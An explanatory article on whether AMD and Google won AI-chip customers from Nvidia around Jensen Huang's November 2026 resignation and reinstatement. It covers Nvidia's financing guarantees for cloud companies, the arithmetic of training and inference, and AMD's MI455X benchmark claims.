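# AMD, Google and Nvidia's customers after Jensen Huang's resignation

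## What did The Information report, and what had happened at Nvidia?

Nvidia is an American company that designs chips for artificial intelligence (AI). It supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Its competitors include Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), another American chip designer, and Google, which first developed AI chips for its own services and now also offers them to other companies. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and led it until he resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. The board reinstated him eleven days later.

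The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* appeared between those two events, on 16 or 17 November. The Information is a subscription technology news site, and the public opening of the article is short. Its reporters wrote there that AI chips from smaller rivals such as AMD "were starting to win converts" even before Huang resigned, and that his departure was likely to reinforce "that shift in sentiment". They gave the example of Cirrascale, a 16-year-old cloud provider with 25 data centers.

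The reporters placed the first converts before Huang's resignation and expected the resignation to play only a supporting role later, though a reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that customers were leaving because he had left. "Converts" and "sentiment" are also vague words. A company might count as a convert after trying a few servers, and sentiment can drift for a long time before anyone cancels an order. The reporters forecast the effect of Huang's exit within five days of it, and his absence turned out to last eleven days.

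The claim about timing has good support from other reporting. In October 2025 AMD agreed to sell OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, its newest AI chip, with the first ones due to start work in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares) for up to 10% of the company. Huang said he was surprised AMD would give so much away before it had built the product, The Information reported at the time. A month later Meta was in talks to rent Google's chips and perhaps install them in its own data centers by 2027, after a similar move by Google to provide up to a million chips to the AI developer Anthropic, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Meta's talks were not an order, but Semafor's *Google is coming for Nvidia* (2025) already described Google as "chipping away" at Nvidia's lead, almost a year before The Information used the same verb in its headline.

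After Huang got his job back, The Information published *Jensen Huang’s Job May Be Even More Difficult Now*, which again dated the growing competition to before his departure, along with doubts about the money Nvidia had committed to its own customers. The article is consistent with the outlet's earlier reporting but doesn't independently confirm it.

### From the first reports to the resignation

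The trouble at Nvidia became public on 29 October 2026, when The New York Times reported that U.S. intelligence agencies had found a close relationship between Huang and a businesswoman, and had determined that she was feeding information to Beijing (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*). She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia. Megaspeed faced accusations of illegally shipping advanced Nvidia chips to China, which it denies.

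On 8 November Nvidia announced an investigation under a committee of independent directors. The board said it had confidence in Huang and "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Two days later Nvidia's independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting U.S. attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to investigate. The same week, President Donald Trump said that the FBI was also investigating.

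In Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, his email to staff of 8 November, Huang at first admitted only that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and he named nobody. The press identified the Megaspeed executive and then, on 11 November, reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive who answered directly to him. The spying remains an allegation, which Beijing denies. Huang confirmed the relationship with the Megaspeed executive in testimony to Congress on 1 December, but said it had never crossed his mind that she was a Chinese agent, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

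Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director the day after the second report, with immediate effect. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement. It made Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, interim chief executive and kept her in charge of its finances. It also appointed the first chair in the board's history, Harvey C. Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, and began a search for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. Jones said he expected operations, "customer commitments" and the product roadmap to continue without interruption.

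### Eleven days, and what followed

The search for a successor never produced a name. A petition to bring Huang back began the day after he resigned and drew signatures from Nvidia staff, investors and Elon Musk. On 17 November Huang said publicly that he would be "honored" to return. Within hours, on that day's earnings call, Jones said the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Trump then lobbied for Huang in public and in private. The board reversed its decision on 23 November.

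This affects how to read The Information's forecast. On 16 or 17 November the exit looked permanent, and a customer considering a large purchase had to allow for an unknown chief executive with unknown priorities. A week later that worry had gone. Customers had at most a week and a half to make any decisions because of Huang's absence, which is very little time in a business where Meta's talks in November 2025 were about chips for 2027.

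Other concerns remained after Huang returned. When Nvidia announced his reinstatement, the board said that "senior levels" of the U.S. government had given it input and that it was confident his return posed no national security risk. It also said it would finish its investigation. Jones stayed on as chair, and Kress returned to being only chief financial officer. By then the board had set up a separate committee of independent directors for national security and export controls, and Nvidia was starting to look for a chief compliance officer, a new post.

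In early December Nvidia told the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission that it would file its quarterly report late because it had found "material weaknesses" in its internal control over financial reporting. These are flaws serious enough that a significant accounting error could go undetected. Nvidia said that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone" and that the auditor PwC's earlier verdict on its controls no longer held, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. Nvidia was still examining whether Huang's relationship with the Megaspeed executive had broken U.S. law or company policy, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"* (2026).

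The question of who will succeed Huang is also open again. On 1 December, a congressman pressed him about his 60 direct reports and the lack of a plan for replacing him. Huang answered that Nvidia prefers to keep a pool of possible chief executives from which the board can choose when needed, NPR reported. So even though Huang has returned, a buyer who worried in November about Nvidia's dependence on him has roughly the same reason to worry in December.

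### What the chips do

An AI language model is, in physical terms, a very long list of numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. To produce the next token, a computer turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers until it has a probability for every possible next token. Each calculation is simple, but each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses all of them needs about 200 billion operations per token.

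An ordinary computer processor can do this, slowly. It has a modest number of powerful cores, which suit long chains of varied instructions. An AI accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same kind of multiplication side by side. Nvidia and AMD sell a type of accelerator known as the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first developed GPUs to compute the colors of millions of pixels at once, and the same parallel design happened to suit AI. Google's accelerator is the tensor processing unit, or TPU, which Google designed for AI arithmetic from the start. ("Tensor" is the mathematicians' word for a grid of numbers.)

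Customers use accelerators for two quite different jobs. Training means computing the parameters from data. The computer guesses the next token in an existing text, compares the guess with the real one, works backward through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and nudges all of them a little. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so a common rule of thumb for the total is

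$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Take the 100-billion-parameter model again and train it on 10 trillion tokens. That comes to $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. One accelerator that sustained $10^{15}$ operations a second would need about 190 years, and ten thousand of them, if they worked together perfectly, about a week. They never do work together perfectly. The accelerators have to exchange results constantly during the run, so the wiring between them and the software that coordinates them count for nearly as much as the chip.

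Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The parameters stay fixed, and there is no backward pass. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or a fifth of a second of arithmetic for that one accelerator. In practice it takes a good deal longer, because the accelerator has to fetch the parameters from memory. Each answer needs far less computation than training, but that computation is repeated for every request as long as the model is in service.

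For a supplier trying to take business from Nvidia, the difference in how training and inference can be divided matters more than the difference in their size. A customer who moves a big training run to another make of chip usually has to move all of it. Inference consists of millions of separate requests, so an operator can try sending a tenth of them to AMD hardware and move them back if the answers come too slowly.

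### Who makes the chips and how customers get them

Nvidia, AMD and Google design accelerators but do not own the factories that make them. All three rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make their main AI chips. Other firms supply the memory, and still others assemble chips, memory and networking into servers and whole cabinets. Huang told Congress, while answering questions about smuggling, that the chips go into computers, which end up in data centers or with cloud services. A customer who switches from Nvidia to AMD gets a different design and seller but still depends on TSMC. AMD and Google also cannot grow faster than TSMC's capacity allows, even if Huang's troubles bring them many new customers.

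The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They buy accelerators in bulk for their own products and rent out the rest. They also design their own chips, so Google is both a customer and a competitor of Nvidia. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer, smaller cloud companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Nvidia has invested in some of its customers. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly get computing power through clouds, but they are large enough that they also negotiate directly with chip designers. Customers have usually rented TPUs from Google Cloud, and the talks with Meta stood out because they included putting the chips in Meta's own buildings.

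This makes it unclear who counts as a "customer" in The Information's headline. Cirrascale is a cloud provider, and a cloud provider that buys a new make of accelerator is betting that its own clients will want to rent it. Companies can also buy from a rival while remaining Nvidia customers. When the news of the Meta talks broke in 2025, Google said that demand was accelerating for both its TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and that it remained committed to "supporting both", according to Capital Brief. Meta also kept working with Nvidia, which announced an expanded collaboration with it on 26 October 2026, three days before the first reports about Huang. Because the market is growing so quickly, AMD and Google can win many orders while Nvidia's sales keep rising.

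Ordinary businesses either rent accelerators from a cloud or buy servers through a reseller or a systems integrator, which assembles and installs the equipment. Some of the earliest direct evidence of shaken customers comes from these businesses, but it is slight. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that, after the board opened its investigation, resellers told the trade publication CRN that a few customers felt uneasy about the security implications and that at least one was holding back a purchase. The head of one integrator described that buyer as a "very conservative company" that did not want to invest while an investigation might still turn out badly for Nvidia or for itself. The buyer was already hesitating before Huang resigned, and its concern was the investigation, which is still running. Martin mentions no order that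 went to AMD or Google instead.

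## Why would a chief executive's departure change which chips customers buy?

Customers rely on Nvidia for more than its chips, which Huang's resignation made no slower or more expensive. Many smaller customers rely on Nvidia's promises to borrow money, and all customers have to guess what it will be selling in a few years. They also need it to stay on good terms with the U.S. government. Huang was involved in all of this. In Ortutay and Huamani (2026), *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described him as the company's chief strategist and dealmaker, and as a political advocate with access to both Washington and Beijing. Like most people who commented on the effects of his exit, she spoke when his departure seemed permanent.

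### Cheaper loans for Nvidia's customers

A neocloud buys accelerators, mostly with borrowed money, and then rents them out. CoreWeave owed $35 billion at the end of June (Gioino, 2026, *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'*). Lenders to such a company have to worry that its clients will leave, or that the chips will lose their value before it repays the loan.

Nvidia reassures the lender in several ways. It buys shares in neoclouds, and owns almost 13% of CoreWeave and a smaller stake in Nebius. It promises some landlords that it will cover the rent on a data center if the neocloud defaults. In July 2026 it also began offering to rent back, at a fixed rate, capacity that a neocloud cannot fill. A promise to cover a company's costs or buy what it cannot sell is called a backstop.

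Kress explained the rent-back deal in August, when she was still only chief financial officer. Nvidia guarantees to pay for a minimum portion of a data center's capacity, which satisfies the banks, and in exchange takes a cut of the rental revenue above that level, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Nvidia's (2026) quarterly report for the three months to 26 July, the cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting computing power from it. The cloud company can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another client offers more, and Nvidia's obligation shrinks as other clients take up the capacity. In effect, Nvidia insures neoclouds against empty data centers on the condition that they buy its equipment.

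Critics call this circular financing because some of the money Nvidia puts into its customers comes back as payment for chips. Kress answered that Nvidia was "not making loans" and that independent investors judge each deal separately, according to The Next Web.

How much could a loss of confidence in these promises matter? Take an illustration with invented figures. A neocloud borrows $1 billion to buy accelerators, and the interest rate turns out to be 10% instead of 8%. If it pays only interest, the two extra points cost it $20 million a year. Lenders may well want their money back while the chips are still worth something, so suppose instead that the neocloud repays the loan in five equal annual payments. Each payment is

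$$A = \frac{rP}{1-(1+r)^{-n}},$$

where $P$ is the loan, $r$ the interest rate and $n$ the number of payments. This comes to about $250 million a year at 8% and $264 million at 10%. If the neocloud has $270 million a year left over after paying for power, staff and premises, the higher rate cuts its surplus from about $20 million to $6 million.

Suppose that a neocloud can borrow at 8% to buy Nvidia's chips because of the backstop, but only at 10% to buy equally good chips from AMD. By the same formula, AMD would have to charge about $949 million to match what Nvidia sells for $1 billion, so the backstop is worth a discount of about 5% in this example. Losing it could change a close decision, but it would have little effect on a customer who thought Nvidia's chips were much better or who would have to rewrite a lot of software to switch.

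Weaker borrowers may not get a loan without the backstop. *The World Without the Kingmaker* (Parekh, 2026) reports an argument by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's support lets companies without investment-grade credit ratings borrow at investment-grade interest rates, and that without it the neocloud business could see a "large contraction". Joe Kaiser, the founder of the investment firm Switchyard Partners, made a similar argument to Gioino. He said that lenders such as Blackstone back a CoreWeave project because they know Nvidia has promised in writing to support it, and that this lowers the interest rate. If lenders decided that the guarantee was "not worth what it was worth a week ago", he said, neoclouds would be at risk. Fortune's headline omitted this condition. Kaiser invests in AI infrastructure, so he knows the business but also has a financial stake in it. He spoke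 on the day of the resignation and named no lender that had changed its terms.

#### How large are the promises?

Parekh passes on a figure from SemiAnalysis of $530 billion in "gross off-balance-sheet guarantees". The amount matches Nvidia's quarterly report only if one adds up nearly everything that Nvidia had promised to spend or guarantee:

| Nvidia's promises as of July 2026, with the OpenAI guarantee of August | Billions of dollars |
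| --- | --- |
| Supplies and manufacturing capacity for its own products | 279 |
| Cloud computing for its own research | 29 |
| Data centers for its own use | 25 |
| Shares in other companies | 25 |
| Equipment and other capital spending | 8 |
| Capacity rented from AI clouds if other clients do not take it | 36 |
| Data center leases that it expects to pass on to others | 20 |
| Guarantees of AI clouds' leases | 3.5 |
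| Guarantees for OpenAI's leases in Ohio | 105 |
| **Total** | **530.5** |

More than half of the total is for memory, manufacturing and other supplies that Nvidia needs for its own products. The guarantees themselves come to $108.5 billion, almost all of it for OpenAI. Adding the rent-back agreements and the leases intended for others brings Nvidia's support for customers to about $165 billion. The part that clearly belongs to AI clouds is just under $40 billion, which is a lot of money for those companies but less than a tenth of the headline total.

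Gioino reports that Nvidia has lined up Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, and that it may backstop up to $125 billion of this. The $125 billion is not among the guarantees in Nvidia's quarterly report.

#### Old promises and new ones

Parekh thought that signed deals looked safe but that new ones would be slower and smaller. He is probably right about the signed ones. A guarantee binds the company whoever runs it, and Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Much of the money would also not be due for some time. Nvidia expects to pay nothing under the rent-back agreements before its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in early 2027, and the OpenAI guarantees take effect in stages from fiscal 2029.

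In mid-November, a neocloud that hoped to finance its next data center with new guarantees from Nvidia could not know whether Huang's successor would be as willing to give them. Vish Nandlall, a consultant, argued in *Nvidia, post-Huang* (2026) that doubts about the guarantees could make it harder for smaller clouds to fund new GPUs, and that capacity would then shift toward hyperscalers and customers with longer-term plans. This would not necessarily help AMD, because a neocloud that cannot borrow buys fewer chips from every supplier. Google could gain even if no neocloud switched to its chips, because clients who could not get capacity from CoreWeave might rent it from Google's own cloud, which offers TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs.

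Such a slowdown would hurt Nvidia. Kress said in August that about half of its data center business came from customers other than hyperscalers (Estrada, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, 2026). The following quarter, AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses brought in $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, out of $107.6 billion in data center revenue. These figures come from secwatch.observer's automated summary of Nvidia's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

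The effect of the resignation would be hard to separate from trouble that had already begun. In October, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* described a week in which investors worried about the debts that neoclouds were taking on. By the end of that month, Elon Musk was warning that more than 200 of these companies could face large-scale failures or mergers. According to Liang (2026), in *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang clash over neocloud survival*, Huang replied that demand was higher than expected and that the shortage of funding would pass. So a neocloud that failed to get a loan in late November might well have failed even if Huang had stayed.

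Huang, who had championed these deals, took charge of them again when he returned on 23 November. Lenders have since had a different reason for caution, because Nvidia admitted weaknesses in the financial controls behind the accounts they use to judge its promises.

### Fear of offending Nvidia

A company that depends on Nvidia for chips, investment and credit has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. One neocloud executive told The Information that Huang's exit had led the company to consider chips from Google and AMD, after it had held back for fear of offending him. Parekh relays this in one sentence of his newsletter and doesn't name the executive or the company.

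This account is the most direct link between a purchasing decision and Huang himself, but it is thin evidence. It comes second-hand from one anonymous executive, and it describes considering a chip, not ordering one. Neoclouds as a group gain if Nvidia believes they have alternatives, so even an anonymous executive had some reason to say this. The fear may be real, but it does not prove that Nvidia ever punished anyone for buying elsewhere.

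Such a fear might come from shortages, though, because some customers have to wait when a supplier can't serve everyone at once. On its earnings call in November 2025, Nvidia's management described the clouds as sold out and listed power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing among the constraints, according to a summary by VectorShift. A small cloud company that gets its accelerators six months late is paying for a building and a power connection with nothing to rent out. It may avoid buying even a few AMD servers in case that affects its place in the line. A hyperscaler has much less to fear, since it has its own chips and Nvidia would lose a lot of revenue without it.

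In at least one case, Nvidia has written exclusivity into a contract. It is guaranteeing up to $105 billion for the Ohio data center, part of a campus that the energy company SB Energy is developing with OpenAI as the tenant. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover defined portions of its lease and power payments. In exchange, the site "will exclusively host NVIDIA AI infrastructure", subject to limited exceptions. The leases run for 20 years, though the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. This contract is better evidence of how Nvidia's money affects the choice of chips than one executive's anxiety, and the exclusivity does not depend on who is chief executive.

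The Ohio deal also suggests that an important enough customer can deal with both companies without fear. OpenAI had agreed to buy AMD's chips in October 2025, and ten months later Nvidia still gave it by far the largest guarantee on its books. The anonymous executive may have been right to think that a neocloud could not do the same, but Huang is back, so anyone who was afraid of offending him presumably still is.

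### Doubts about Nvidia's plans

A company that builds a data center around one make of accelerator expects to buy the next few generations too, so it cares who decides what they will be like. SemiAnalysis took the strongest position, arguing that Nvidia was built for one man and is a different company without him. Parekh, who reports this argument, did not fully agree with it.

Some of the doubt concerned Kress. The Information reported that she had tried to restrain Nvidia's riskiest deals and had pushed back on a $250 billion backstop for OpenAI, which Nvidia then split into two parts, according to Parekh. The terms in Nvidia's quarterly report are consistent with this account. Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment and kept an option to support roughly another 3.8 gigawatts.

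Ortutay and Huamani, writing for the Associated Press, instead call Kress "a key force" behind the strategy of investing in customers. In August she publicly defended it, saying she expected excellent returns and that "our risk is limited". The two accounts are compatible, because a chief financial officer can help build a lending program and still balk at its largest deal. A neocloud could reasonably have expected somewhat smaller backstops under Kress than under Huang, but had little reason to expect none.

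Nvidia gave its customers a fairly clear answer about its products. Its current rack-scale system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is already in use. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 and the Feynman generation in 2028, and that Kress said supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. Hyperscalers got Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for its predecessor. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to roughly 75%.

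The forecast is better evidence than the sales of how customers reacted to Huang's exit. Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October, before the first reports about Huang, so its record revenue could not reflect their reaction. The forecast came out five days after he left. Nvidia's managers wanted to reassure people, but having to withdraw the forecast a few months later would have embarrassed them badly. Kerravala concluded that Nvidia had shown it could carry on without its founder for now, but had yet to show who would decide its direction later.

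Engineers begin work on an accelerator years before anyone can buy it. When Huang resigned, Nvidia had already planned everything customers could order in 2026 or 2027, so a new chief executive would not have visibly changed its products until near the end of the decade.

A late product would unsettle customers sooner than a resignation would. Kyber, the rack-scale system that Nvidia planned for Rubin Ultra, with many more accelerators in one cabinet than today's, has reportedly been delayed. A customer who was counting on Kyber for a particular building would have a practical reason to look at AMD's rack instead. But Nvidia announced Kyber while Huang was in charge, and a technical delay would have happened under him too. Switching to AMD because of the delay would be ordinary competition that happened to coincide with a scandal.

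Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, expected a broader change. He told Ortutay and Huamani that chip buyers could become "much more reluctant to concentrate their purchases with a single source". This was a prediction, and he cited no buyer who had done so. Still, his point remains more relevant than most after Huang's return, because the affair showed customers that their main supplier could lose its leader within two weeks of the first bad headline. They can guard against another such shock by keeping a second supplier.

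### Security worries and export rules

In November, customers mostly asked about security. Bob Venero, chief executive of the Florida reseller Future Tech Enterprise, said customers wanted to know whether anything could put them at risk "from a cybersecurity perspective". He did not believe so, but thought Nvidia should reassure them about its supply chain. "When you say China, people are going to ask about it", he said (Burke, Haranas and Martin, 2026, *Nvidia Partners Tell Customers ‘Not To Fear’*).

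The spying allegation is about leaked information, not tampering with chips, and a customer who feared tampering would want technical evidence whichever company had made the chips. Even so, a bank or a defense contractor may avoid a supplier under investigation simply because it does not want to explain the purchase to its own board.

Huang's return settled only part of this. Trump said that, according to the attorney general, the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. But Trump also told Nvidia to continue investigating its own compliance with U.S. export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

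Export rules could in principle hurt Nvidia more than the questions about Huang. For several years the U.S. government has limited which AI chips American companies can sell to China, and Ortutay and Huamani expected the scandal to prompt calls for stricter limits. *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an account of the earnings call by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, lists new U.S. export rules among the uncertainties facing Nvidia. One such rule took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

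Nvidia has little revenue left to lose from stricter rules on direct sales to China. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it sold only about $50 million worth of the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with export rules, in a market that Huang put at about $50 billion a year. Its forecast of about $130 billion in revenue for the quarter that ends in January 2027 assumes no sales of data center computing products to China.

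The new rule on data centers outside China could cost Nvidia more, since neoclouds that buy its chips may rent them to Chinese clients. But the rule applies to advanced AI chips generally, so a neocloud presumably could not get around it by buying from AMD. The Chinese chipmaker Huawei is more likely than AMD to benefit from a stricter policy. Lee thought Chinese AI companies might also rush to secure computing power abroad before the rules tightened, which would temporarily increase business for data centers that use Nvidia's GPUs.

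### What the resellers expected

The resellers who spoke to Burke and colleagues at CRN did not expect the resignation to reduce demand. Venero said that large companies need to invest in AI "regardless of who is running the company". C.R. Howdyshell, the chief executive of the Ohio reseller Advizex, broadly agreed. The other two, both anonymous, were the chief technology officer of an American reseller and the person in charge of partner alliances at a global one.

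All four work for companies that make money by selling Nvidia's products, and Advizex has won an award from Nvidia. The two anonymous sources both spoke of reassuring customers. The technology officer planned an "offensive approach", contacting his company's larger customers before they lost confidence, and called reassuring them "our job right now". The alliances director was telling clients that it was business as usual, but admitted to CRN that "a lot of things are up in the air right now".

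The resellers were also speaking on the day Huang resigned, when their customers had barely had time to read the news, so they could only say what they expected. Kress had a few more days to ask around before she told investors on 17 November that customers, suppliers and partners were "all 100% behind us". But she had an even stronger interest in saying so, and CRN also reported that week that a buyer was holding back a purchase, which makes "100%" hard to take literally.

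Resellers know their customers, however, and a buyer who needs only a few servers can delay at little cost. The largest buyers have less freedom to wait, because a new data center costs money every month it stands empty. Even the CRN buyer had only postponed its order, and the people who expected a bigger shift to AMD or Google could not cite a cancelled order either.

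## Why do customers want AMD chips for running AI models?

On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, AMD announced that its newest accelerator, the MI455X, had beaten Nvidia's by up to 30% in an inference test. AMD had run the test in October, so the timing was probably a coincidence. Customers already thinking about a second supplier now had a performance claim to consider too.

The MI455X holds 50% more memory than Rubin, the GPU in Nvidia's current racks. Following one request through the machine shows why memory matters so much for inference.

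### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user pastes in 32,000 tokens of documents, roughly 80 pages, and asks for an 8,000-token analysis. The model is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that chipmakers still use for comparisons. It has a design called a mixture of experts. Most of its 671 billion parameters sit in separate blocks, or "experts", and a small routing step picks a few experts for each token, so each token uses only 37 billion parameters.

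The computer first reads the prompt, a step called prefill. It already has all the tokens, so it can process them in parallel, fetching a block of parameters from memory once and applying it to thousands of tokens before fetching the next. At two operations per active parameter per token, this prompt takes about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations. AMD lists the MI455X's peak speed as $40.3 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second with four-bit numbers, so prefill takes at least 0.06 seconds. Fetching the whole model once, 336 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, takes only a quarter of that time, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. In practice prefill is slower, because no chip sustains its peak speed and the model also has to relate each token to all the earlier ones.

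Decode, the writing of the answer, works differently. The model has to settle each token before it can start on the next, and for every new token the GPU has to fetch the active parameters from memory again. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, that is 18.5 gigabytes per token. The MI455X's memory delivers 23.3 terabytes a second, according to AMD's specifications and to Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*. This rate, the memory bandwidth, puts a ceiling on the speed of a single answer:

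$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}} = \frac{23.3 \times 10^{12}}{18.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1{,}260.$$

The arithmetic for one token takes about 2 microseconds and fetching the data from memory takes about 800, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Writing the answer takes over six seconds, about a hundred times as long as reading the prompt, even though the prompt has four times as many tokens. Operators can generate tokens faster than this by spreading the model over several GPUs to combine their bandwidth, or by using software that drafts several tokens ahead and checks them all in one pass.

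Bandwidth alone gives AMD only a small lead. Rubin's memory delivers up to 22 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 1,190 tokens. When AMD (2026) launched Helios, its rack-scale system, in July, it put its bandwidth advantage at 6%. In November it claimed up to 20%, Peddie reports, although the MI455X was no faster. AMD was presumably using a version of Nvidia's rack with slower memory for comparison, at about 19.4 terabytes a second per GPU.

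### Serving many users at once

No operator can afford to give each user a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars, so many users share each one. Once the GPU has fetched a parameter, it can use that parameter for hundreds of conversations in little extra time, because its arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Each user's answer arrives somewhat more slowly than if they had the GPU to themselves, but the total output is far higher.

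CoreWeave, for example, published results from running DeepSeek-R1 on 68 of Nvidia's older Blackwell GPUs with 16,384 requests in progress at once. Together the GPUs produced 441,740 tokens a second, or 6,496 each. The average user received about 27 a second, which is still faster than most people read.

A mixture-of-experts model makes this sharing harder. Each token needs only a few experts, but several hundred users' tokens together need nearly all of them, so the GPU has to fetch almost the full 336 gigabytes at every step. On a single MI455X, that takes about 14 milliseconds and limits each user to about 70 tokens a second. Engineers get around this by dividing the experts among all 72 GPUs in a rack. Each GPU then fetches less than 5 gigabytes per step, and the rack sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs.

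That works only if the GPUs can exchange data very quickly. According to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, Nvidia's connection, NVLink, was for two generations the only way to get top performance from such models. Before Helios, even customers who liked AMD's chips therefore had a sound technical reason to run the largest models on Nvidia's. Helios is the first AMD system to connect 72 GPUs as NVLink does, and its links match Nvidia's newest at 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU.

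### What fits in memory

On 12 November, AMD introduced the MI450X, a second GPU for Helios racks. It has the same arithmetic speed and bandwidth as the MI455X but a third less memory.

| | AMD MI455X | AMD MI450X | Nvidia Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 432 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | up to 22 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs in the rack | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
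| Network connection out of the rack | 2,400 Gbit/s | 2,400 Gbit/s | 1,600 Gbit/s |
| Room left after loading DeepSeek-R1 at four bits | 96 GB | does not fit | does not fit |

Peddie writes that workloads above 288 gigabytes need the MI455X. That is a little too strict, because an operator can split a model across two MI450Xs and accept more traffic between them. The MI450X should be cheaper to buy, but AMD has published neither a price nor a date on which customers can get one. (The MI400 family also includes the MI430X, for scientific simulations. It can do 288 trillion operations a second with 64-bit numbers, against 5 trillion for the MI455X, and AMD expects to have it available in 2027.)

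Memory also has to hold the conversations. During prefill the model computes a set of intermediate results for every token, and the GPU keeps them so that it does not have to reprocess the prompt for each new token. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, or KV cache. Its size varies a lot between models. At 70 kilobytes per token, which is roughly right for DeepSeek-R1, the conversation above fills 2.8 gigabytes by the time the answer is complete, and one MI455X has room for the model and 34 such conversations.

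The difference between AMD and Nvidia is easier to see for a whole rack, where the GPUs can share one copy of the model. AMD's Helios has 31 terabytes of memory, enough for DeepSeek-R1 and about 11,000 of these conversations. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 has 20.7 terabytes, enough for about 7,300. The GPU also has to read a conversation's cache for each new token, so long conversations use bandwidth as well as memory. By the end of this answer, the maximum speed for a single user has dropped from 1,260 tokens a second to about 1,090.

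Either rack has memory to spare for short chats. The extra capacity helps most with long documents and with AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and build up a long history. When the memory is full, the operator has to keep new users waiting, move caches to slower storage, or delete some of them and repeat the prefill later.

### AMD's test against Vera Rubin

In AMD's October test, Helios ran DeepSeek-R1 at 21,333 tokens a second per GPU. AMD compared this with Nvidia's latest result in MLPerf, a set of tests that the industry consortium MLCommons runs under common rules. Nvidia entered a Vera Rubin NVL72 in the September 2026 round, and its *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the output as 1,183,327 tokens a second from 72 GPUs, or 16,435 per GPU. AMD's figure is 29.8% higher, so the arithmetic behind "up to 30%" is right.

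Both figures are for MLPerf's "offline" scenario, in which the machine gets all the questions at once and can answer them in any order. The questions come from well-known tests of mathematics, science and programming, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. This is similar to processing a pile of company documents overnight, but much less like running a chatbot, whose users want the first words within a second or two.

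AMD also ran its test in its own laboratory and did not submit the result to MLPerf, as Peddie points out. He advises buyers to compare the precision settings and software versions. A GPU runs a model faster with less precise numbers, but the model may make more mistakes. MLPerf requires the model to be at least 99% as accurate as it is with 16-bit numbers, and the comparison with Nvidia is fair only if AMD met the same standard.

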